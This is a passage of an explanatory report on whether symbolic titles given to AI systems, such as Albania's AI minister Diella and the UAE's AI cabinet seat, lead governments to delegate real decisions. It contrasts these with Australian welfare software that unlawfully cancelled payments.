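# Symbolic grants of authority to AI and whether they lead to real delegation

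## What is a symbolic grant of authority to an AI, and when has it become real?

A symbolic grant of authority is a title, seat, name or ceremony that presents an AI system as having authority while giving it little or no power to decide. Governments have named AI systems as ministers and cabinet advisers, and companies have listed them as board members and employees. No known study directly tests whether such grants make AI systems more likely to make real decisions later.

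The most famous of these grants came in September 2025, when Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister. Reuters reported in *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. Fourteen months later, Rama announced that the government was ready to start building the procurement system. Diella awards no contracts, and decision-making will remain human, according to the summary in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* from the Media and Information Agency, the government's press office.

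By contrast, Australian welfare software that nobody ever gave a title cancelled the income support of 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). An official first judged whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse for repeatedly missing obligations such as appointments. If the official saw no excuse and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which officials "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials could spare, for instance, someone who missed a morning appointment and turned up that afternoon. Nobody changed the software, and officials never made the additional judgement about whether to reduce or cancel the payment. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

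The Australian case is an example of substantive delegation, in which a system's output settles a matter unless a person steps in, or no person is able to step in. The program applied a fixed rule and few people would call it AI, which shows that substantive delegation doesn't require a sophisticated machine. The case is also unusual because the program's output continued to settle the matter even though Parliament had just given people more power to decide.

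The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less will usually refrain for fear of choosing something worse, provided the two want roughly similar things. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. The same happens when a boss is too busy to learn enough to disagree.

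Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates with careers and preferences of their own. Their point about rubber-stamping seems to apply to software even without those assumptions, because it requires only a superior who knows too little to object. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, also concludes that systems that propose the menu of options can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final sign-off.

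So a title, a legal power and actual influence can each exist without the other two. Diella has a title. The Australian officials had a legal power after 2022, but it made no difference to who lost their payments. The software had that influence, although the law treats decisions made by such programs as those of the department's secretary, its most senior official.

### Five signs that a grant has become real

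Political scientists faced a similar problem when they studied how states delegate powers to international bodies. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) warn that grouping different types of authority together leads to misleading generalisations. They add that the extent of a delegation depends on its legal effect and on the independence of the body that receives it. Five signs, adapted to AI systems, distinguish grants of authority in the same way.

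The first sign is a legal power to decide, meaning that a law, charter or contract makes the system's output binding. A press release doesn't do this. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws a comparison with American constitutional law, under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated authority. That rule governs agencies and doesn't apply directly to chatbots, but a grant that names no task and no standard doesn't even resemble a legal delegation. Legal power is the easiest sign to check but also the easiest to be fooled by, as the Australian case shows.

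Grants of authority also differ in the range of matters they cover. A system may make the final decision on whether a form is complete but have no say in who gets the money, so "the AI decides" means little unless we know which decisions it makes.

The third sign is how often people overrule the system. If reviewers reverse one recommendation in two hundred, the recommendations may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped checking them properly. Psychologists call the second possibility automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. An organisation could tell the two apart by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many its reviewers catch. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Even a healthy overruling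 rate doesn't show whether the system left out options that reviewers never saw.

The fourth consideration is access to documents and money. The same paper distinguishes recommending an action from executing it, because execution removes a chance for prior review, and points out that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation. An AI "member's" system permissions are therefore probably a better guide to what it can do than its letter of appointment.

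The last test is how hard the arrangement is to undo. A leader can withdraw a title with an announcement, but undoing the Australian arrangement took longer. After the secretary paused the unlawful cancellations on 4 July 2024, 45 more people automatically lost their payments under a neighbouring provision, which the secretary didn't pause until late September. According to *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, from the employment department (DEWR), the repair also includes reworking decision processes and guidelines, and the government has set aside money for compensation.

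In the following invented case, all five signs indicate that the grant of authority is symbolic. A city committee of seven people awards small grants to sports clubs and arts groups, and receives about 400 applications a year. At a ceremony, the mayor declares an AI system the committee's "eighth member", but the bylaws still give votes only to the seven people. The system writes a one-page comment on each application, working from the public summary, and the members go against its advice in 150 of 400 cases. It can't open an applicant's accounts or move money. A clerk could remove it by deleting its name from the website.

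Three years later the title and the bylaws are the same, but 2,000 applications now arrive each year. The system reads tax filings and bank records. It pays 200 of the smallest requests without anyone's signature, sends 1,500 refusals and passes 300 applications to the members. Any member may call back a refusal, and last year they called back nine. Among the 300 they read, they still reject the system's ranking about a third of the time. The two clerks who used to sort the applications have left, and nobody else knows how to do their job.

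The first sign hasn't changed, but the other four have. The city has in substance delegated refusals and small payments, while people still decide the larger grants, so any single verdict on "the eighth member" would be wrong. It is also unclear whether the ceremony mattered, since five times as many applications and two fewer clerks might have produced the same result without it.

### The precursor claim and its rivals

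The precursor claim is that symbolic grants cause or speed up later substantive delegation. On this claim, a city is more likely to delegate real decisions within, say, five years if the mayor holds the ceremony than if the mayor doesn't, given the same budget, software and backlog. A weaker version is that the ceremony only brings forward delegation that would have happened anyway. A broader version is that one city's ceremony makes delegation more likely in other cities.

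Nobody can observe the same city both with and without the title. Observers can only compare how often bodies that gave titles later delegated with how often other bodies did, and the two groups may differ in much more than the title. At least five rival accounts are therefore possible.

| Explanation | Order of events it predicts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor claim | Title first, then delegation by the same body on related matters | Titled bodies delegate more, or sooner, than equally keen bodies without titles |
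| Earlier enthusiasm for AI produces both | Either order, though usually the title first because it costs less | Equally keen bodies delegate at the same rate with or without a title |
| The title replaces real change | Title first, then little or nothing | Titled bodies delegate later than their peers, or never |
| The title hides human power | Title first, then decisions credited to the AI that people in fact steer | Outcomes follow the wishes of whoever controls the system's inputs |
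| The title provokes resistance | Title first, then protests, lawsuits or bans | Opponents cite the title, and delegation stalls where they win |
| Delegation comes first and needs no title | Delegation first, with a title afterwards or not at all | Most real delegations turn out to have no title behind them |

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart. A title needs little more than an announcement, while delegation needs working software, a budget and often a change in the law. A government keen on AI will therefore tend to grant the title first, even if the title has no effect. This means dates alone can't show whether the title led to delegation or was just an early sign of the government's enthusiasm. Comparing governments that were equally keen beforehand could show this, as could internal records that staff extended a system's powers because of its title.

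Replacement and concealment both appeal to sceptics, but they are different charges. The first is that little happens behind the title, and the second is that people are acting behind it. The journalist Sula (2026) makes the second charge in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle funds. Even if this accusation were proved, it would not show whether the title made later delegation to an AI more likely.

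The last row is a weaker objection than it looks. Delegation without a title, as in Australia, proves that titles aren't necessary, but the precursor claim is only that they make real delegation more likely. The untitled cases do threaten the claim's importance, because if most real delegation arrives through routine software upgrades, people who watch the ceremonies will miss most of it.

Several of these accounts could also be true of the same grant. A ministerial title might anger parliament while making civil servants more comfortable letting the system sort their files. The precursor claim is about the net effect, which could be close to zero even if both effects are strong.

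### Why "B followed A" proves little here

There are few cases, so a difference in delegation rates could be due to chance. Suppose that ten bodies give an AI a title and three of them delegate real decisions to it within five years, while one in five similar bodies that give no title does so. Even if titles had no effect, there would be about a one-in-three chance that three or more of the ten would delegate.

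Diella was appointed little more than a year ago, so the absence of real delegation so far is poor evidence that none will come. A later delegation would also be poor evidence that the appointment led to it. The use of AI in offices is growing almost everywhere, so a government that delegates authority to AI in 2027 might have done so without a symbolic grant in 2025.

A list of cases drawn from the news will contain too many titles and too few quiet delegations, because titles attract more publicity. *Albania in 2025*, a review of the year by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, suggests that the virtual minister may be what the world remembers about Albania that year. The Australian software had no such publicity, and it ran unlawfully for more than two years before the department paused the cancellations. Journalists and researchers also keep checking on the famous cases, so they are more likely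 to notice delegation when it follows a title.

Officials announce more than they do. In an undated speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said the move of all procurement to AI was at an advanced stage, with "a very high percentage of the workflow no longer involving human intervention". The speech is hard to read as a record of delegation, because Rama said on 17 November 2026 that building the system could now start. He unveiled a second named assistant for procurement the same day, as an Albanian news site reported in *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026).

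Sometimes the symbolic grant never took place. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* ran a story about an Estonian project to design a robot judge, and the idea spread widely. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project or even the ambition for one. The AI Justice Atlas's *Estonia* (2026) does describe a semi-automated procedure for small claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer automatically issues orders based on what the parties submit. Someone relying on headlines could assume that the robot judge reported in 2019 led to the automatic orders described in 2026, and count Estonia as support for the precursor claim even though Estonia never created the symbol.

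## What has Albania's AI minister been allowed to decide?

Albania's AI minister, Diella, answers questions and fetches documents on a government website, and its avatar has given a speech in parliament. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would award public contracts, but there is no good evidence yet that it has handled any part of one.

### From chatbot to minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians request official documents and deal with government agencies. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a briefing from a Canadian law firm. By September, it had helped users with about a million inquiries and documents, according to Semini's *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025).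 This is the only large body of work known under Diella's name, and it involves little decision-making. For example, someone who asks the portal for a birth certificate gets what the civil registry already holds, however the chatbot words its reply.

In September 2025 Rama named Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and promised to hand it tender decisions step by step, which he said would make procurement "100 percent free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU has repeatedly raised corruption as a key issue for its bid. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, cites a count of 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases.

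Diella first appeared in parliament on 18 September 2025, when an avatar of a woman in traditional Albanian dress spoke for three minutes from two large screens. Opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption but, as Semini noted, didn't explain how. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The vote approved the whole government's programme rather than an AI that awards contracts, and a programme doesn't make a system's output binding on bidders.

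In October Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning one AI assistant for each member of parliament from the governing Socialist Party. The assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed, suggest replies during debates and provide information on EU law. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. They would have no vote, so they would be advisers at most. The plan gives more reason to worry about the power of the prime minister's office than about the power of AI, because all 83 assistants would serve one party, and members who missed a debate would learn about it from software that the prime minister had arranged.

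### Who answers for Diella?

President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stays with him. A year later, Rama told the United Nations that "no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility", according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), a Kosovo newspaper's report of the speech. He added that every decision that affects the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a name that people can call to account behind it.

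It is less clear whose name that would be if software ruined a tender. Albania amended its procurement law to allow for AI in 2024, the year before Diella became a minister. Brojka lists the permitted uses:

- helping officials draft requests for proposals
- supporting electronic auctions and "dynamic purchasing", in which buyers hold quick competitions among suppliers who have already qualified
- freezing and unfreezing a tender automatically, depending on the response to a complaint
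- monitoring whether contractors do what they agreed to do.

The amendments don't set out how agencies should buy or monitor such a system, or which institution is liable when it fails. As of May 2026, AKSHI hadn't answered Brojka's questions about this. If a company lost a contract because of a software error, the buying agency, AKSHI and the supplier might all blame one another.

The automatic freeze would be the closest thing to real delegation in the Albanian case if software could suspend a tender without an official's agreement. Brojka reports that the law provides for this, but not that anyone has activated it. The permission also predates Diella's title and doesn't depend on it.

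Opponents also objected that the constitution doesn't allow a non-human minister. The avatar's speech in parliament was partly a reply to them, and included the line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Diella has kept the title. In November 2026 the Albanian news site 24 Orë still called it a minister, in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The objection probably has little practical significance at the moment, because striking down the title wouldn't change the prime minister's powers. But if a contract award ever rested on Diella's output alone, a losing bidder would have money at stake and a specific decision to ask a court to annul.

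The lawsuit that followed Diella's promotion is about the use of an actor's image and has little bearing on delegation. Anila Bisha had signed a contract that let the e-Albania assistant use her image until the end of 2025, according to an AFP story carried by the Black Belt News Network. After the assistant became a minister, a computer-generated version of Bisha addressed parliament, which she says she never agreed to. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that in February 2026 she sued the Council of Ministers and others at the Administrative Court in Tirana and asked the court to suspend the use of her image. The government denies misusing her likeness. Diella was still presenting government policy, by video message, nine months after she sued. If Bisha won completely, Diella could be given a new face, but it would not gain or lose any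 power over tenders.

### The investigation of the agency that built it

The most damaging news of Diella's first year was a corruption investigation into AKSHI. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises reporting on the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. As of mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two owners of technology companies, but had indicted none of the four, and the investigation was still open. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property,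 vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, which weakens the accusation by the journalist Sula and the opposition that Diella was a cover for theft. The alleged theft took place in the same agency, but nobody has shown that Diella was used to hide it. The case does support a more modest worry about who would run an AI procurement system, because if the charges are true, the officials in charge of the government's software were corrupt.

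Even a clever tender system might do little to counter coercion. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened him with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If the automatic freeze had been running, the software would have suspended each tender when he appealed and presumably let it proceed when he withdrew the appeal. Every step would have looked correct in the log. An official might have wondered why one man had dropped a dozen appeals, but would not have asked if the kidnappers were paying him.

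### What Diella is now supposed to do

Diella's promised role has changed several times. At first it was to award all tenders. By late 2025, according to McCarthy Tétrault, the plan covered only four preparatory tasks: drafting the terms of reference, specifying who is eligible to bid, setting price limits, and checking that submitted documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review each recommendation before it became official, and an audit trail would let people trace how each decision was made.

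Preparatory work can decide who wins a contract. If the terms for a laptop contract specify a screen that only one supplier sells, no other supplier can win. But four reviewed drafts are much less than the power to award contracts, and the retreat took only a few weeks.

In May 2026, Brojka understood from public information and inquiries that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement. If so, "Diella" is more a brand than a piece of software. The government can put the name on a portal assistant, an avatar, 83 parliamentary aides and a tender system that may share little code. A future headline about Diella gaining new powers could therefore be about a newly purchased program. Brojka describes the announcements as political communication bordering on public relations.

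Rama set out the current plan on 17 November 2026, at the launch of a model in which the Central Purchasing Operator, a specialised body, handles procurement for ministries. Diella would hold a virtual file on every business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so that bidders would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. This is roughly Diella's e-Albania job again, but with more at stake, because a company could be disqualified before anyone has looked at its price if a register wrongly shows an unpaid tax bill.

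Rama then went further. In the text that the Media and Information Agency published, he says that technical specifications, price limits, and the examination and evaluation of bids will all be *nën mbikëqyrjen e Diellës*, "under Diella's supervision". Bid evaluation was not among the four tasks of 2025. In the earlier plan people checked Diella's work, but "supervision" seems to mean that Diella will check the work of others.

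Yet the government also promises that people will keep making the decisions, and Rama repeated this in remarks quoted in Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. His phrase was *përsëri e njeriut*, which can mean that decisions will "again" or "still" belong to people. "Still" is the more natural reading, as there is no sign that people ever stopped making them. But in the same remarks he looked forward to a time when Diella and a new assistant called Gjoni would be "much more in command of the process". Gjoni would handle a series of procurement processes that Rama didn't specify.

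These statements are compatible only because "supervision" is so vague. Suppose five companies bid to repair a school. In one version of the system, three officials score the bids, and Diella flags that one of them gave full marks to a company that left out a required guarantee. In another, Diella scores all five bids and an official signs the ranking. People legally make the decision in both versions, but in the second, real authority would pass to the software if the official had little time to study the bids and almost never changed the order. It isn't clear from Rama's statements which version Albania is building.

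He did offer one safeguard beyond an official's signature. He said losing bidders would be able to check the record of the process by hand, sheet by sheet. This could help, because a company that has just lost a contract has a strong motive to look for mistakes and an overworked official doesn't. But scores are hard to contest without the reasons for them, so the safeguard depends on what the sheets contain. A company that never bid because the specification ruled out its product also isn't a losing bidder, so it may never see the record.

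None of this was running when Rama spoke, although he said Diella was preparing to offer solutions for each stage. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had given a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into public tenders, at a signing ceremony with UNOPS, the UN agency that advises on procurement. The Media and Information Agency's notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, is undated and doesn't mention Diella. But the agreement provided six months of UNOPS support, and Rama described UNOPS as assisting the purchasing body in November 2026, so Ibrahimaj most likely meant autumn 2027.

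When the system does open, its effect will be hard to see in the usual statistics. Rama boasted at the launch that procedures negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, against 32.3% in the EU. These figures predate the new system, so the AI minister did not produce them. They may also miss corruption, since the AKSHI case suggests that a tender can look competitive on paper and still be rigged. A better measure would be whether prosecutors and losing bidders find fewer rigged tenders among those that went through the new system than among similar ones that didn't.

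### How real is the grant so far?

By the five signs set out earlier, Diella's position is still symbolic. No known law makes its output binding on a bidder. Rama said that a few days before the launch the government had approved further amendments to the procurement law, which he described as completing Albania's alignment with EU directives. The text of those amendments is a better place than any speech to look for a change in Diella's legal powers.

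Diella's role is much narrower in practice than in the plans. Its demonstrable work is guiding people around a website and helping them get documents. Brojka's paper on AI in Albanian procurement identifies no tender that Diella drafted, checked or scored. An isolated trial could have escaped notice, but if Diella routinely handled tenders, that would be hard to miss, and Rama would have good reason to mention it.

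We can't tell how often officials overrule Diella, because there are no known recommendations to overrule. If the system keeps the promised audit trail, officials could publish from the first day how many of Diella's drafts and rankings they changed, and in which direction. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that the government had promised auditable decisions but hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

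The biggest change in the plans would be access to forty registers, which would give the system a view of every bidder that no single official has today. So far, Rama has described the system reading documents, not signing contracts or paying anyone.

Rama could withdraw the title tomorrow with very little disruption. Withdrawing the procurement system after a few years of use would be more disruptive, because businesses would have stopped keeping their own certificates and officials would have had less practice at writing specifications and scoring bids. A procurement expert interviewed by Brojka was already concerned that unquestioned automation could erode this kind of knowledge, and wanted staff trained before automation was introduced.

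Earlier enthusiasm for AI fits Albania best of the explanations compared in the previous section. The government was already using AI to translate EU legislation and align Albanian law with it. It put AI into the procurement law in 2024, launched the chatbot in January 2025, and in August 2025 published a draft AI strategy that included automating parts of procurement. Diella became a minister in September 2025. The government would probably have tried AI in tenders even without a minister, so the new system is weak evidence at most for the precursor claim.

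Bid evaluation is the one part of the Albanian story where the title might have expanded the plans for AI. It doesn't appear among the uses that Brojka lists from the 2024 amendments, but it does appear in Rama's plan of November 2026, after the title was granted. Having publicly promised an incorruptible minister, Rama may have found it hard to then offer software that only fills in forms. This is a guess about his motives, and better AI models could explain the wider ambition just as well.

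Publicity also seems to have worked against delegation. When Rama promised manual checks and human decisions, he mentioned that the *New York Times* had opened a debate about Diella. A software purchase without publicity would not have attracted that debate, and Rama might not have made the promise. This is weak support for the idea that titles provoke resistance, and the resistance was mild, since the objections and table-banging stopped neither the title nor the plans. The EU may have had as much influence as the critics. Albania hopes to join by 2030 and will have to adopt the EU's AI Act. Brojka points out that a procurement system might escape the Act's "high-risk" category if it only does preparatory work that a person later reviews, so the government has its own reasons to keep a human signature on every award.

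The charge that the title replaces real change can't be judged until the deadline in autumn 2027. If that passes with another named assistant and no tenders, the charge will look much stronger. If the system opens on time, the useful comparison will be with countries equally keen to join the EU that never appointed an AI minister.

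## What followed when other governments gave AI systems seats and titles?

The United Arab Emirates announced a cabinet seat for an AI system in June 2025, and ten months later announced a plan to move half of the federal government's work to AI. Nothing on that scale followed the robot citizen, the AI adviser, the AI spokesperson or the AI election candidates that appeared in other countries. Judged only by dates, the UAE is the best evidence that symbolic grants are a precursor to real delegation, but the seat probably made little difference, because the country's leaders were planning to automate government before they created it.

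### From an advisory seat to half the government

In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and regularly suggest changes. The official forecast was that this would make law-making up to 70% faster, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The next month the Cabinet's secretariat introduced the system to more than 120 officials, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025).

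On 20 June 2025, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, starting in January 2026. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists its tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, offering technical advice and making policies more efficient. The official text does not mention a vote, and an opinion article in The National, *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025), called the system a "non-voting member".

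The far more ambitious plan of April 2026 was to move half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic systems carry out a series of steps, such as checking an application, looking up records and issuing a permit. The aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Sheikh Mohammed said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopted the new systems.

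Later that month the Ministerial Development Council became the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. It reviews proposed policies and laws and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, and it would now also supervise federal AI projects. If the plan announced in 2025 took effect on schedule, an AI system had already been an advisory member of the council for about three months. Yet the official notice, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, does not mention that member.

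In May 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the first services to convert, in four categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* doesn't list the individual services, so it's unclear whether the software would be doing things like renewing licences or refusing visas. The Cabinet also approved AI training for 80,000 employees and told every ministry to set up a team under its minister to carry out the conversion.

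### What does the AI member do in a meeting?

The government has published almost nothing about how the National AI System takes part in Cabinet meetings. No public minutes show what it contributes, which papers it receives, or whether ministers hear from it before they decide. The government has not officially credited it with changing a decision. Its stated task of analysing the councils' decisions "in real time" could mean commenting on decisions ministers have just made or writing the briefings for them, which would give it much more influence.

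It isn't clear that the system took its seat in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's undated topic page, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of all these boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment on federal boards to January 2026. But neither describes a meeting, and both may have just repeated the original announcement.

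Then, on 2 September 2026, the Cabinet launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor", which is odd if an AI adviser had already been attending for eight months. The official account, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, calls the Advisor a new step but doesn't say how it relates to the earlier system. The Advisor may be the promised member, delivered late and under another name. It serves the Cabinet and the renamed council, which were both on the 2025 list, but no equivalent has been reported for the boards of government companies.

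The Advisor consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item before the Cabinet. They compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". The Advisor also tracks whether ministries carry out decisions and, according to the technology site tbreak (2026), links new topics to past Cabinet decisions. For example, a minister who proposed a higher fee for work permits might get a revenue estimate, a list of what other countries charge and a reminder that the Cabinet had frozen the fee two years before. That could easily change the minister's mind, but outsiders could only tell if the government published the recommendations alongside the decisions.

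At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a potentially more important measure, "a system to issue Cabinet decisions", supported by agentic AI and intended to provide continuity and speed. The software might draft decisions and circulate them for ministers to approve between meetings, or some decisions might go out without ministers looking at them. The first reading is much more likely, since the text places the system "within a governed framework" and describes the AI everywhere else as making recommendations. Still, the rules of this system are a better place to look for real delegation in the UAE than the advisory seat.

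The closest thing to a report of influence concerns a different body, the Executive Council of the emirate of Abu Dhabi, which first used an agentic AI platform in a meeting in September 2026. AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes", according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The council's chairman approved the expansion of a "liveability" strategy and a nurseries project. It is unknown whether the AI changed either of them.

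### How much will the software decide?

So far the federal programme has produced more preparation than delegation. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 officials attended a workshop in August 2026 to launch its "strategic track", under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that the renamed council was reviewing a second phase by September. In November the Cabinet approved Mira, an AI assistant that would help people use government services from March 2027. The government has published no count of services in which software already makes the final decision.

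The 50% target is hard to interpret because official texts apply it to different things: sectors, services, operations and tasks. Federal bodies ran 1,633 digital services in 2025. If each service counts once, the government could reach the target by converting 817 simple ones, such as changes of address, and leave every contested decision to officials. The government could also report 50% if software took over half of all decisions about visas, fines and benefits, which would transfer far more power.

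A new UAE federal decree-law lets federal bodies use AI in carrying out their functions and making decisions without amending each separate law, as Al Amir reported in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* on 8 December 2026. AI systems may analyse and recommend, but the law forbids them to exercise discretionary powers. Federal bodies must classify the risks of each system and match human oversight to them. They must also inform people when AI plays a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them.

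A ban like this would probably have allowed the Australian welfare software to cancel payments while the law required cancellation, and forbidden it once the law made cancellation optional. But the ban would not have stopped the unlawful cancellations by itself, because someone would still have had to update the software.

The decree-law also provides that using AI doesn't count as delegating a body's powers. That settles who is legally responsible, but not who has real authority. If an agent refuses 10,000 licence renewals a month for missing documents and an official reviews only those that people appeal, the agent's output settles most of the cases. This is substantive delegation under the definition used here. The decree-law therefore allows a great deal of delegation in routine matters, but makes the broadest reading of "autonomous decision-making" hard to carry out lawfully.

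### Did the seat lead to the programme?

One strategy probably produced both. When the prime minister announced the seat, The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* placed it in a long series of AI policies. The UAE appointed a human minister for AI in 2017. In January 2025, five months before the seat was announced, Abu Dhabi launched a strategy to become the world's first fully AI-powered government by 2027. *Abu Dhabi reviews plans to become world's first AI-enabled government by 2027* (Alomar, 2025) reported that senior officials were reviewing that plan in autumn 2025, when the federal seat had not yet taken effect.

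Abu Dhabi and the federation have separate governments, but the ruler of Abu Dhabi is also the president of the UAE. The federal programme of April 2026 was announced as carrying out his directives. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the task force that runs the programme. In February 2025 he predicted that AI would advance civilisation faster than ever before. These leaders would have been interested in AI even without an AI member of the Cabinet.

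The government's own history of the programme also leaves out the seat. The Dubai Media Office traces the plan to 20 years of digital government, including the UAE Pass identity system and the appointment of the AI minister. Because the government values world firsts, it would have had good reason to mention the first AI member of a cabinet if it saw the seat as a step towards the programme. The omission is suggestive but weak evidence, since officials might also have left out a seat that had come to nothing.

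The official announcements of April and June 2025 mention no trial of an AI adviser, but Middle East AI News reports that successful trials in the Cabinet in early 2025 led to AI members on every board and then to the Cabinet AI Advisor. If that were right, it would better support the precursor claim, because each small grant would have given ministers the confidence to make the next one. But the newsletter, which discloses that it uses AI for writing and editing, is unreliable on a related point. In June 2025 it reported that the law-making system had already sped up legislation by 70%, a figure the government had given as a forecast only two months earlier.

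The seat may have had a smaller effect. The government had promised the Cabinet an AI member and would have been embarrassed to deliver nothing, which could have hastened the Cabinet AI Advisor. If so, the symbolic grant led to a working system, but that system still only advises.

The performance reviews seem more likely than the seat to lead to real delegation. A director general who is assessed on how quickly they adopt AI has a strong reason to let software close cases, whether or not an AI also advises the board.

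The seat's effect would be hard to measure even with good data, because the government promised one to every federal board from the same month, which leaves no federal boards without one for comparison. Researchers could compare boards that consult the system often with boards that ignore it, but the first group would probably have been more in favor of automation to begin with.

We also can't learn much from the UAE about whether titles provoke resistance. The seat caused no visible protest, but the country has no political parties and its government tolerates little public criticism.

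### A citizen, an adviser and a spokesperson

At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The government didn't explain which rights or duties this involved. Critics pointed out that Sophia had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian, at a time when Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. The robot continued to make public appearances, but no known Saudi law gave robots rights or powers as a result. Saudi Arabia did set up a data and AI authority in 2019 and has invested heavily in AI, but its wish to depend less on oil is a better explanation for this than Sophia's citizenship. Citizenship is also a poor test of whether symbolic grants lead to real delegation, because ordinary citizens don't make decisions on the state's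 behalf.

In March 2023, Romanian Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă presented Ion as an honorary adviser at a government meeting, where it spoke to him from a mirror-like device. Its job was to collect opinions that Romanians posted on social media or sent in through a website, and summarise them for the government. This could have given Ion some influence, since a summary of a million posts leaves out nearly everything people wrote. But no known government decision rests on its summaries. Ciucă left office that June, when the coalition parties swapped the premiership as they had agreed. Ion was his project, which later prime ministers could ignore without consequence, and there is no sign that they gave it a larger role.

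In May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry gave an AI a narrower role, introducing Victoria Shi, a computer-generated spokesperson for consular news with the face and voice of the singer Rosalie Nombre. Ministry staff wrote and checked her statements, and each video carried a QR code linking to the official text so that viewers could spot fakes. Shi therefore had less discretion than a junior press officer, who sometimes has to improvise an answer.

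Ukraine later gave an AI system a larger role than that of spokesperson. In September 2025 the government launched an AI assistant on Diia, its online services platform, that could deliver an income certificate in the chat. The assistant is much more likely to have grown out of Diia, which had been putting state services online since 2020, than out of the AI spokesperson that read out consular announcements, which was a different ministry's project.

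### Candidates and party leaders

Voters have also had chances to give an AI authority, and they have turned them down.

| AI | What its backers proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
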